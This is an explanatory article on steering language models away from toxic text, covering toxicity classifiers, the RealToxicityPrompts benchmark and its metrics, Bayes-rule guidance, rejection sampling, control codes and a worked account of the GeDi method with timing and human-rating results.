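# Steering language models away from toxic text with classifiers and style-conditioned models

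## What does it mean to steer a language model away from toxic text as it writes?

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, and a model trained on it can produce insults, slurs or threats even after a harmless opening. One remedy is to retrain the model on cleaner text, but for a large model that takes more computing power than most researchers have. Steering leaves the original model, called the *base model*, unchanged. At each step a second, usually smaller model, called the *guide*, scores the words that could come next, and those scores shift the base model's probabilities for the next word.

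Most of the methods date from 2019 to 2021. Researchers tested them mainly on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, but the arithmetic works for any model whose next-word probabilities are available.

### From a prefix to the next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a prefix (the unfinished text so far) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

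$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prefix, $x_t$ is the next token and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how a random draw can go wrong with a model that has to name the capital of Australia. Canberra gets the highest probability, but Melbourne and Sydney get some too, so the draw will sometimes land on one of them. Always taking the most likely token would avoid that mistake, but it makes models repeat themselves in longer passages. Most systems therefore sample after discarding the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the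 smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, often 0.9. With either method, the same prompt can give a different text each time, so one clean answer is weak evidence that the next twenty will be clean.

### What counts as toxic

A toxic comment is usually defined as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the home page of Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. In practice, people read comments and vote, and a classifier learns to predict the votes. *When computers learn to swear*, Google's announcement of the service, described the score as how similar a comment is to ones that people had called toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues,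 2019), also from Jigsaw, calls the task inherently subjective.

Jigsaw also published much of the labelled data through competitions on the website Kaggle. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) describes two of the datasets. The first contains comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and uses six labels; 21,384 comments are labelled "toxic" and only 689 "threat". The second, Civil Comments, contains almost 2 million comments from a system that news sites used. Typically, three to ten people rated each comment.

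Researchers convert raters' votes into labels in different ways. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) labeled a comment toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic, and non-toxic only if none did. They discarded the disputed comments in between, which left about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) kept the disputed comments and trained their classifier on the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. Two classifiers trained on the same comments can therefore disagree about a borderline one.

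The output is a number between 0 and 1. Welbl and colleagues point out that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more confident that the text is toxic, not that the text is nastier. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. Most papers use 0.5 as the threshold for calling a text toxic. Most of the published results on steering rely on scores from Perspective API, although it has well-documented biases and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service.

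### Harmless prompts, toxic continuations

The standard test is a set of 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took from English web pages. They scored sentences with Perspective API and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in two, scored the halves separately, and used the first half, about twelve tokens long, as the prompt. Roughly 22,000 prompts are toxic by the 0.5 rule and 77,000 are not.

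Researchers test a model by having it continue each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and scoring each continuation for toxicity. *Average maximum toxicity* (some papers write "expected maximum toxicity") is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2 after non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues measured an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. After toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. Some of the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text looked harmless but ended in an open quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

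GPT-2 can have a toxicity probability of 0.48 even if far fewer than half of its continuations are toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce that value, since $1 - 0.974^{25}$ is about 0.48. Prompts vary in risk, so the true average rate is higher than 2.6%. Both measures also rise with the number of draws, so results from ten continuations per prompt cannot be compared with results from 25. *Safety rate*, which *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, avoids this problem because it is the share of single continuations that score below 0.5 for toxicity.

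At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are openings of sentences that went on to become toxic, since half of the sampled sentences scored 0.5 or more as a whole but only about a fifth of the prompts did. The sample deliberately included many toxic sentences because toxic text is rare and a random sample would contain little of it. The test is good for comparing methods, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter abuse.

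Evidence suggests that a language model's toxicity comes from its training text. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set scored as toxic. When they trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, its toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77, while further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.23. Welbl and colleagues trained a model from scratch on only the least toxic 22% of a web collection called C4, and this probability fell from 0.44 to 0.17.

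Newer collections also contain such material. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that three large web collections, including C4, are 2.1% to 4.1% toxic. Their definition is broader than Perspective's because it also includes disinformation and guides to crime. Only 0.6% of C4 is toxic by Perspective's definition.

Newer models produce less toxic text mainly when their makers have also trained them to follow instructions. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) report a toxicity probability of 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after non-toxic prompts and 2.6% for its instruction-tuned version. After toxic prompts, the figures were 98.8% and 62.8%. Their description of how they calculated this probability differs from the usual one, so readers can safely compare these figures with each other but not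 with GPT-2's.

### The rule behind steering

Let $c$ stand for the wanted style, here "non-toxic". The base model supplies $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of a token after a prefix. Steering needs $P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$, the probability of the same token among those texts that turn out non-toxic. There are two ways to write the chance that the next token is $x_t$ *and* the text turns out non-toxic:

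$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(c \mid x_{<t}, x_t) \;=\; P(c \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

Now divide both sides by $P(c \mid x_{<t})$. This term is the same for every candidate token, so it changes only the scale:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;P(c \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$$

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the guide's probability that the text will have the wanted style, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

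Take the prefix "The review was a load of" and suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens can follow.

| Token | Base model | Guide: text ends up non-toxic | Product | Steered probability | With the guide's value cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crap | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| nonsense | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| detail | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The products add up to 0.50, the chance that an unsteered text with this opening ends up non-toxic. After steering, "nonsense" becomes more likely than "crap", and the sentence keeps its meaning. The last column multiplies by the guide's value raised to the third power. That exponent is the *guidance strength*. A strength of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives Bayes' rule, and larger values steer more strongly than the rule justifies. At 3, the most likely word is "detail", which is polite but changes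 the meaning of the sentence.

At strength 1 the rule has an attractive property. Over a whole text, the guide's values for the intermediate prefixes cancel out, since each one appears once on top of a fraction and once underneath. What remains is

$$P(x \mid c) = \frac{P(x)\,P(c \mid x)}{P(c)}$$

which is the whole-text version from which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start. A perfect guide would make toxic texts rarer and leave the odds between any two equally clean texts exactly where the base model had them.

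Real guides are imperfect because the factor $P(c \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$ is hard to estimate. It refers to the finished text, but the guide has only a fragment. The guide also has to estimate a value for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, at every step. The steering methods differ mostly in how they estimate this factor. Yang and Klein train a classifier on unfinished texts, Liu and colleagues replace the factor with a ratio of two language models' probabilities, and *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) gets the values for all tokens at once from a language model that has learned both styles.

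### Drawing until a text passes

Rejection sampling is a much simpler way to get clean text from a base model. The model writes a text, a classifier scores it, and the model starts again if the score is too high. It needs no access to the model's probabilities, and the classifier reads complete texts, like those it was trained on. It also does not distort the base model's distribution over the texts that pass, as Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*.

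Welbl and colleagues tested filtering on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They drew up to four continuations, stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and kept the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. They filtered with a separate classifier because they used Perspective API to measure the results. Toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.05 after non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 after toxic ones. The Plug and Play method, which uses a classifier to adjust the base model's internal state at every token, reduced it only to 0.25 and 0.76 on the same model. Plug and Play is also slow. Gehman and colleagues timed it at 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so drawing four plain continuations is much faster. Any steering method has to beat this filtering baseline as well as the unsteered model.

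Rejection sampling takes longer when draws pass less often. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the expected time per accepted text as inversely proportional to the probability that a draw passes. If nine draws in ten pass, the extra time is trivial, but if one in a hundred passes, the model has to generate a hundred texts on average to get one. Longer texts also pass less often. If each sentence passes nine times in ten, independently of the others, a text of twenty sentences passes about 12% of the time. When the second sentence fails, the model still writes the other eighteen before the text is rejected.

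The method doesn't work for some requirements. Yang and Klein asked a mid-sized GPT-2 to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre, a rhyme and a proper sentence ending, and it failed on all 154 openings. Non-toxic text is far easier to produce in most settings. It is harder when the prompt is strongly toxic, and probably also when the task is to rewrite a toxic sentence, because a model that stays faithful to an insulting sentence will tend to keep the insult each time it is sampled.

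A closely related method, *reranking*, generates a fixed number of complete candidates and keeps the one with the best score. The amount of computation is predictable, but if every candidate is toxic, the output will be too. Reranking is also easy to combine with steering.

### Control codes, and why they are not enough

A model can also learn $P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$ directly. Keskar and colleagues did this with CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model. Every stretch of its training text began with a *control code*, a label for the source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or the name of a Reddit forum. After training, the model writes in the style of whichever code the user picks. Given the prompt "A knife", it wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the code Horror, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under Reviews. Models of this kind are called *style-conditioned*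 (or class-conditional) language models.

CTRL's codes work well for requesting a kind of text, but Krause and colleagues argue that they are less useful for controlling what not to generate. They also argue that CTRL's output tends to resemble the source behind the code, whatever the prompt is about. For example, a user who picks the "Wikipedia" code to avoid insults gets polite text that also reads like an encyclopaedia.

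Gehman and colleagues tried a code for toxicity itself. They put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" marker in front of documents, trained GPT-2 further on them, and then placed the "nontoxic" marker before each test prompt. After non-toxic prompts, toxicity fell only slightly, with average maximum toxicity going from 0.51 to 0.49 and toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.44. A likely reason is that ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the text after the marker, but not for making its predictions differ between the two markers. Since most non-toxic text looks like text in general, the model can predict well while almost ignoring the marker.

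Later work has given codes a larger role. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) marks training segments "good" or "bad" according to a score from the start of training, then has the model generate text after the "good" marker. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting the address "en.wikipedia.org" before the output lowers its toxicity, and does so more in a model that saw web addresses during training. That test used no prompt, however, and results from CTRL show that this matters. Under its Wikipedia code, CTRL was clearly less toxic than the other models when it wrote without a prompt, but when it continued a non-toxic prompt, its toxicity probability was 0.44, close to GPT-2's 0.48. The immediate context seems to outweigh the code. GeDi instead uses a style-conditioned model to guide generation, by comparing its predictions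 under the wanted and unwanted codes.

### Two tasks and how to measure them

So far the task has been *continuation*, in which the model gets a prompt and writes what comes next. The second task is *rewriting*, in which the model gets a toxic sentence and has to produce a civil one with the same meaning. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "cmon man, the article was complete trash!" A civil version still has to convey that the article was bad. The base model here is a paraphraser, which takes the source sentence as input at every step, and the guide pushes its word choices towards the civil style.

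A continuation may avoid toxicity by changing the subject, which would count as a failure in a rewrite.

For continuation, the two toxicity measures from RealToxicityPrompts need company, since a model that prints the same bland phrase every time would score perfectly on both. *Perplexity* serves as the check on fluency. It expresses how surprising a text of $T$ tokens is to a reference model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

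Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. Liu and colleagues use GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, as the reference model. *Distinct n-grams* measure variety. Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 are the numbers of different single words, pairs and triples among the 25 continuations of a prompt, divided by the length of the text, so repetition lowers them. Researchers still use this set of measures. For example, *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports toxicity, perplexity, Dist-2 and Dist-3 for its own method and for the older methods.

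Perplexity is the weakest of these measures. In Yang and Klein's couplet experiment, plain GPT-2 scored 44.3 and Shakespeare's own lines scored 333.8. Lower scores are better, and they go to text that the reference model finds more probable, which only partly tracks how good the writing is. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, reject perplexity for evaluating rewritten text because it has no upper limit and because unnatural sentences made of common words can score well.

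Rewriting has its own measures, which Dale and colleagues took over from Krishna and colleagues:

- ACC, style accuracy, is the share of outputs that a classifier calls non-toxic.
- SIM, content similarity, compares the source and the output through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence.
- FL, fluency, comes from a classifier that learned from human judgements of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable.

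Each one is easy to satisfy alone. Copying the input gives excellent similarity, and answering every sentence with "Thank you for your comment" gives perfect style. The joint score J therefore multiplies the three for each sentence $x$ before averaging over the test set $X$:

$$J = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{ACC}(x)\cdot\text{SIM}(x)\cdot\text{FL}(x)$$

Krishna and colleagues score each sentence 0 or 1 on ACC and FL, so an output that is ungrammatical or still toxic gets zero no matter how faithful it is.

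Combining the measures before or after averaging can change which system ranks highest. Krishna and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless system for making informal sentences formal, which either copied its input or returned a random formal sentence. When they averaged each measure over the test set and then combined the averages, the useless system scored 58.9 and two serious systems scored 58.7 and 58.5. Under J, which combines the measures for each sentence before averaging, the useless system scored 7.3 and the serious ones scored 20.0 and 18.6.

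## How can a style-conditioned model score every possible next word?

For every token in the vocabulary, the steering rule needs the probability that the text will turn out non-toxic if that token comes next. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a guide has to supply that many probabilities at every step. In 2020, Krause and colleagues at the software company Salesforce developed GeDi (short for "generative discriminator"), which gets all of these probabilities by running one small language model twice.

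### Two runs instead of fifty thousand

An ordinary toxicity classifier takes one text and returns one number. To score every candidate for the next token, a program would have to append each token in the vocabulary to the prefix and run the classifier separately on each result. That takes 50,257 runs for a single step and about a million for a twenty-token continuation. BERT, a widely used model that processes text in both directions at once, needs even more computation. A new token at the end changes its internal state for all the earlier tokens, so it has to process the whole text again for each candidate.

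A language model returns a probability for every token each time it reads a prefix. GeDi uses a style-conditioned language model trained on comments that each had a control code in front. It runs this model on the current prefix twice, once with the code for non-toxic text in front and once with the code for toxic text. If a token has a probability of 0.02 under the non-toxic code and 0.18 under the toxic one, its appearance is nine-to-one evidence that the text is toxic. The two runs give both probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so GeDi can score them all with simple arithmetic.

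Krause and colleagues estimate that a style-conditioned model needs about 10,000 times less computation than a left-to-right classifier for vocabularies of more than 20,000 tokens. The guide's two runs can happen in parallel, and each processes only the newest token because the guide keeps its internal state from earlier steps.

The same comparison turns a language model into a classifier of whole texts. In their announcement of the method, Krause and colleagues give the example "It was amazing, I loved it!" with made-up losses. A loss here is a negative log-probability, so a lower loss means the text is more probable. The sentence has an average loss of 2.4 per token under a code for positive reviews and 2.9 under a code for negative ones, so the model classifies it as positive.

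The guide and the base model must share a vocabulary, since the program matches their probabilities token by token, but they can differ greatly in size. Krause and colleagues used a guide with 345 million parameters to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion.

### Bayes' rule over the text so far

Let $G$ stand for the guide's probabilities, $c$ for the wanted code and $\bar c$ for the unwanted one. The text up to and including a candidate token is $x_{1:t}$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this text belongs to the wanted class:

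$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} G(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} G(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c) + P(\bar c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} G(x_j \mid x_{<j}, \bar c)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the whole text under the wanted code, times the prior probability $P(c)$ of that class. The denominator is the numerator plus the same quantity for the unwanted code. Only the factors for the candidate token are new, since the others were computed at earlier steps.

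In this form, the rule works badly on long texts. The example sentence has about eight tokens, and a gap of 0.5 per token gives odds of $e^{4}$, or 55 to 1, in favour of "positive". If a text of a hundred tokens had the same gap, the odds would be $e^{50}$ to 1, and no single word could change the classification. Krause and colleagues report that the guide gives every candidate a probability close to 0 or 1, which is useless for choosing between them.

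Their remedy is to divide by the length of the text. They raise each product to the power $\alpha/t$, where $\alpha$ is a scale that the guide learns in training:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,G(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{P(c)\,G(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{\alpha/t} + P(\bar c)\,G(x_{1:t}\mid \bar c)^{\alpha/t}}$$

The effect is easier to see in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x_{1:t})}{P(\bar c \mid x_{1:t})} = b + \frac{\alpha}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\log\frac{G(x_j\mid x_{<j},c)}{G(x_j\mid x_{<j},\bar c)}$$

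Dividing the sum by $t$ gives the average evidence per token. The bias $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, which is zero when both classes are equally likely beforehand. With $\alpha = 1$ and no bias, a text with a gap of 0.5 per token gets a probability of 0.62, regardless of its length. With $\alpha = 4$, it gets 0.88.

### One step by hand

The guide's probability then enters the steering rule with an exponent $\omega$, the guidance strength:

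$$P_\omega(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

Suppose the prompt is "What a terrible" and only three tokens can follow. All the numbers in this example are invented. Both classes are equally likely beforehand, $\alpha$ is 1, and we count only tokens after the prompt, so the next token has $t = 1$.

| Token | Base model | Guide, non-toxic code | Guide, toxic code | Probability of non-toxic | Steered, $\omega = 1$ | Steered, $\omega = 30$ |
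|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.000 |
| mistake | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.015 |
| plan | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.985 |

For "idiot", the guide's two values give $0.02/(0.02+0.18) = 0.1$. The guide's values in each column don't add up to 1 because its vocabulary contains many other tokens. At $\omega = 1$, the base model's 0.50 for "idiot" falls to 0.05, or 0.14 after rescaling, and "mistake" becomes the most likely word.

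Krause and colleagues used $\omega = 30$. At that strength, the chance of "idiot" falls to about one in $10^{25}$, as intended. But "mistake" almost disappears too, although it is harmless and was 1.5 times as likely as "plan" under the base model. The guide's safety score was only slightly higher for "plan" than for "mistake", 0.7 against 0.6, but raising the ratio of these scores to the thirtieth power gives a factor of about 100 in favor of "plan".

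The choice matters even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Krause and colleagues used this method with a penalty on words that had already appeared. Under greedy decoding, the unsteered model in the example writes "idiot", the model steered at strength 1 writes "mistake", and the model steered at strength 30 writes "plan".

### Why the strength is so high

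An exponent of 30 is less extreme than it looks in longer text, because the guide averages its evidence over all tokens. A token at the hundredth position counts a hundredth as much as it would at the first. Suppose the same three candidates come up later in a text whose earlier tokens were equally likely under both codes. At the tenth token, the guide's probabilities of non-toxic text are 0.45 for "idiot", 0.51 for "mistake" and 0.52 for "plan". At the hundredth, they are 0.495, 0.501 and 0.502.

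| Steered probability at $\omega = 30$, $\alpha = 1$ | idiot | mistake | plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Tenth token | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Hundredth token | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Base model, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At the tenth token the method works as hoped, with almost no probability left on the insult and the rest shared by the two harmless words. At strength 1 it would hardly have worked there, because "idiot" would still have had a probability of 0.46. By the hundredth token the insult is still the most likely word, even at a strength of 30.

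A little calculus shows what sets the pressure on a single token. Write $p$ for the guide's current probability that the text is non-toxic. When one token changes $p$ only slightly, the steering multiplies that token's probability by approximately

$$\left(\frac{G(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)}{G(x_t\mid x_{<t},\bar c)}\right)^{\omega\,\alpha\,(1-p)/t}$$

up to a constant that is the same for all tokens. The exponent falls as the text grows, and a larger $\alpha$ delays the fading without stopping it. It also depends on the text so far. If the text already looks toxic, $1-p$ is near 1 and the pressure is high. If it looks clean, the pressure eases.

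Length normalisation therefore has a drawback as a model of toxicity. A reader who finds one slur in a comment of a hundred words will probably call the comment toxic, but the guide's average barely moves. Removing the normalisation would not solve the problem. Suppose each token in a text of a hundred tokens is 10% more likely under the non-toxic code. Without normalisation, the odds are almost 14,000 to 1 in favour of "non-toxic". If "idiot" comes next, they fall to about 1,500 to 1, which is still a probability of 0.999. At $\omega = 30$, steering would then favour "plan" over "idiot" by only 2%. With normalisation, it would favour "plan" by 54%, which is weak but noticeable. Normalisation gave Krause and colleagues a signal that fades slowly instead of one that stays close to 0 or 1.

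### The filter

After weighting the tokens, GeDi removes some of them. It ranks all tokens by the guide's probability of non-toxic text and keeps them from the top down until their steered probabilities total at least $\rho$ (rho). It also keeps every token for which the guide's probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$ (tau), since tokens that the guide confidently classifies as non-toxic don't need to be discarded. It then sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept.

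The standard settings were $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.8$. In the example at $t = 1$, no token passes 0.8. "Plan" ranks first, and its steered probability exceeds 0.2 at either strength, so the filter stops there and keeps only "plan". At $\omega = 1$, a $\rho$ of 0.5 would also have kept "mistake", and only a $\rho$ above 0.86 would have kept "idiot". A low $\rho$ makes the filter strict. The filter is usually less drastic with a real vocabulary than with three words, because many tokens have similar values and a fifth of the total probability can be spread over many of them.

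The filter and the exponent are rules of thumb. Krause and colleagues write in their announcement that the combination worked well in practice, but that the exact details perhaps matter less, because the guide's probabilities can be used in many ways once they have been computed for every token.

### Sentences that ended too early

When Krause and colleagues used GeDi against toxicity, these settings tended to make the guided model end its sentences early. The formulas suggest why. The test prompts were often hostile already, so $p$ was low and the pressure on each new token was near its maximum. A full stop or an end-of-text marker is an ordinary token with its own probability under each code, and after a hostile opening it is one of the safest choices because stopping keeps the text from getting worse.

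Krause and colleagues solved this by adding a bias of 2 in favour of the non-toxic class and raising $\tau$ from 0.8 to 0.97. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and adding 2 gives 3.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.967. The new threshold therefore lets through nearly the same tokens as the old one did without the bias. If $\tau$ had stayed at 0.8, the filter would have passed every neutral token and quite a few suspicious ones.

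The bias changes the weighting. For a text that looks neutral, it raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.88, so $1-p$ drops from 0.50 to 0.12 and the pressure on each token falls to about a quarter of what it was. In the three-word example, before the filter, "mistake" rises from 1.5% to 38%, "plan" falls from 98.5% to 62%, and "idiot" stays below one in a billion. The bias leaves words usable when the guide scores them as slightly less safe than the other candidates, but still blocks those it scores as clearly toxic. Lowering $\omega$ uniformly would probably give a worse result.

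### What the contrast cancels

When GeDi's guide model writes alone, with only the desired control code in front of the text, it has the same flaw as CTRL. It produces text like its training data, which all comes from one source, whatever the prompt is about.

Comparing the codes removes most of the guide's preference for the topics in its training data. Suppose a guide trained on positive and negative movie reviews assigns "cinematic" a probability of 0.0100 under the positive code and 0.0080 under the negative code, and assigns "kitchen" 0.0001 and 0.00008. "Cinematic" is a hundred times more likely than "kitchen" under both codes, but the ratio between the codes is the same for both words. Dividing each word's positive probability by the sum of its two probabilities therefore gives 0.56 for both. If the guide's probability is the product of a part that both codes share and a part that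 differs, the shared part cancels, and the base model alone determines whether the text is about films or kitchens.

Krause and colleagues tested this on prompts from books, using a guide that had learned sentiment from IMDb movie reviews. In one prompt, a woman called Tracy greets two visitors. When the guide continued the text alone under the positive code, the scene turned within a few lines into a review of a film the narrator had seen at the theater, praising the cast and director. When the guide instead steered GPT-2, the visitors stayed in the room and looked at a map together, and the text became warmer. According to the announcement, human raters found the guided texts as book-like as those of plain GPT-2, and the guide controlled sentiment and tone well compared with the baselines.

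The samples also show how much changing the tone can change the content. For a prompt about a Saudi Arabian passenger on a plane, plain GPT-2 generated text in which people suspected the passenger of being a terrorist. With the positive guide, the passenger smiled and said thank you. The guide's score does not measure truth, and another guided sample, about a machine learning paper, kept GPT-2's knowledge of the field but attributed invented praise to a real computer scientist.

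Comparing the two codes cancels out only what they share. A guide for toxicity learns from comments on Wikipedia's talk pages. Words like "article" and "edit" occur in both polite and abusive comments there, so they have little effect on steering. But if abusive comments in the training data mention a certain group of people more often than polite ones do, the group's name becomes evidence of toxicity, and a high $\omega$ amplifies its effect along with that of insults.

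Because the codes can be ordinary words, the guide can sometimes steer text toward a topic it wasn't trained on, which a classifier with a fixed set of outputs can't do. For topics, Krause and colleagues used "true" plus the topic's name as the wanted code and "false" plus the name as the unwanted one. They trained a guide on four news topics, then gave it the new code "climate". With this guide, GPT-2 continued a prompt about a shocking finding with a report on the acidity of the oceans. The guide started out as a smaller GPT-2, so it already had a representation of the word "climate" and could compare its predictions with and without it.

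### Training the guide to tell the codes apart

GeDi's training adds the reward that Gehman and colleagues' "nontoxic" marker lacked, a reward for making different predictions under different codes. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

The generative part $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the usual loss of a language model. For $N$ training texts, where text $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and the true label $c^{(i)}$, it averages how badly the model predicts each token behind the correct code:

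$$\mathcal{L}_g = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}, \qquad \ell_i = -\frac{\log G\big(x_{1:T_i}^{(i)} \mid c^{(i)}\big)}{T_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the average loss per token of text $i$.

The discriminative part $\mathcal{L}_d$ runs the model behind both codes, applies Bayes' rule with length normalisation, and measures how badly the result predicts the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\big(c^{(i)} \mid x_{1:T_i}^{(i)}\big)$$

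The example sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" had a loss per token of 2.4 under the correct code and 2.9 under the wrong one. Its generative loss is therefore 2.4, and with $\alpha = 1$ its discriminative loss is 0.47. If further training lowered the two losses to 2.2 and 2.7, the generative loss would improve, but the discriminative loss would stay at 0.47 because the gap between the codes would be unchanged. If the losses instead became 2.4 and 3.4, the generative loss would stay at 2.4, and the wider gap would lower the discriminative loss to 0.31.

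The generative part of training keeps the guide a language model, even though steering depends on the gap. A model trained only on the gap could assign odd probabilities under both codes, as long as their ratio was right for complete texts. During generation, the guide has to score single tokens after unfinished prefixes, so it needs sensible predictions for those too. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance, and a low value improves classification accuracy but worsens next-word prediction.

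Krause and colleagues report that the mixed loss made their models significantly better classifiers than the generative loss alone and helped them steer more effectively. Training took several hours on a single GPU, far less compute than retraining a large model. It needs to be done only once, since the same guide works for any base model with the same vocabulary.

### What human raters thought

For the toxicity experiment, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on Wikipedia comments released by Jigsaw. They then took 100 prompts designed to trigger toxic text more often than usual, and had people rate one continuation per prompt from each model. Raters scored toxicity as 1 (non-toxic), 2 (somewhat toxic) or 3 (clearly toxic). They also scored linguistic quality from 1 to 4, and were told to judge it independently of toxicity. Krause and colleagues tested two versions of the guide.

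| Model | Toxicity (1 to 3) | Linguistic quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi, first version | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi, second version | 1.13 | 3.25 |

The scale starts at 1, so plain GPT-2's average of 1.45 was 0.45 above the cleanest possible score. The two guides lowered the average to 1.17 and 1.13, cutting that gap by 62% and 71%. With 100 texts per model, the difference between the guides is too small to say which was better. The averages also don't show how the ratings were spread. A score of 1.45 could come from 45 somewhat toxic texts among 100, or from about 22 clearly toxic ones, and someone running a chatbot would view those two cases quite differently.

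The quality ratings are perhaps more surprising than the toxicity ratings, since strong guidance usually makes text less natural. The first version scored higher than plain GPT-2, though the announcement describes this gain as bordering on statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the second version scored about the same as GPT-2. The safest reading is that the raters saw no loss of quality.

They rated only quality and toxicity, and some of the published samples suggest that those ratings miss whether a continuation fits its prompt. After the words "You should just kill", plain GPT-2 continued with "yourself". The guided model wrote "this one" and then explained how a coach can assign players to teams with a spreadsheet. After "Do I look like I give a", GPT-2 continued with a curse, while the guided model wrote "good impression?" and gave some advice about being in the public eye. Both of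 the guided model's texts are harmless and grammatical, but neither follows the apparent meaning of its prompt.

### What the guidance costs in time

Krause and colleagues timed generation with GPT-2 XL. It took 0.060 seconds per token without guidance, 0.095 seconds with GeDi (58% more), and 3.116 seconds with the Plug and Play method, GeDi's main competitor at the time. GeDi was therefore about 33 times faster than Plug and Play, and generated a twenty-token continuation in about two seconds rather than about a minute.

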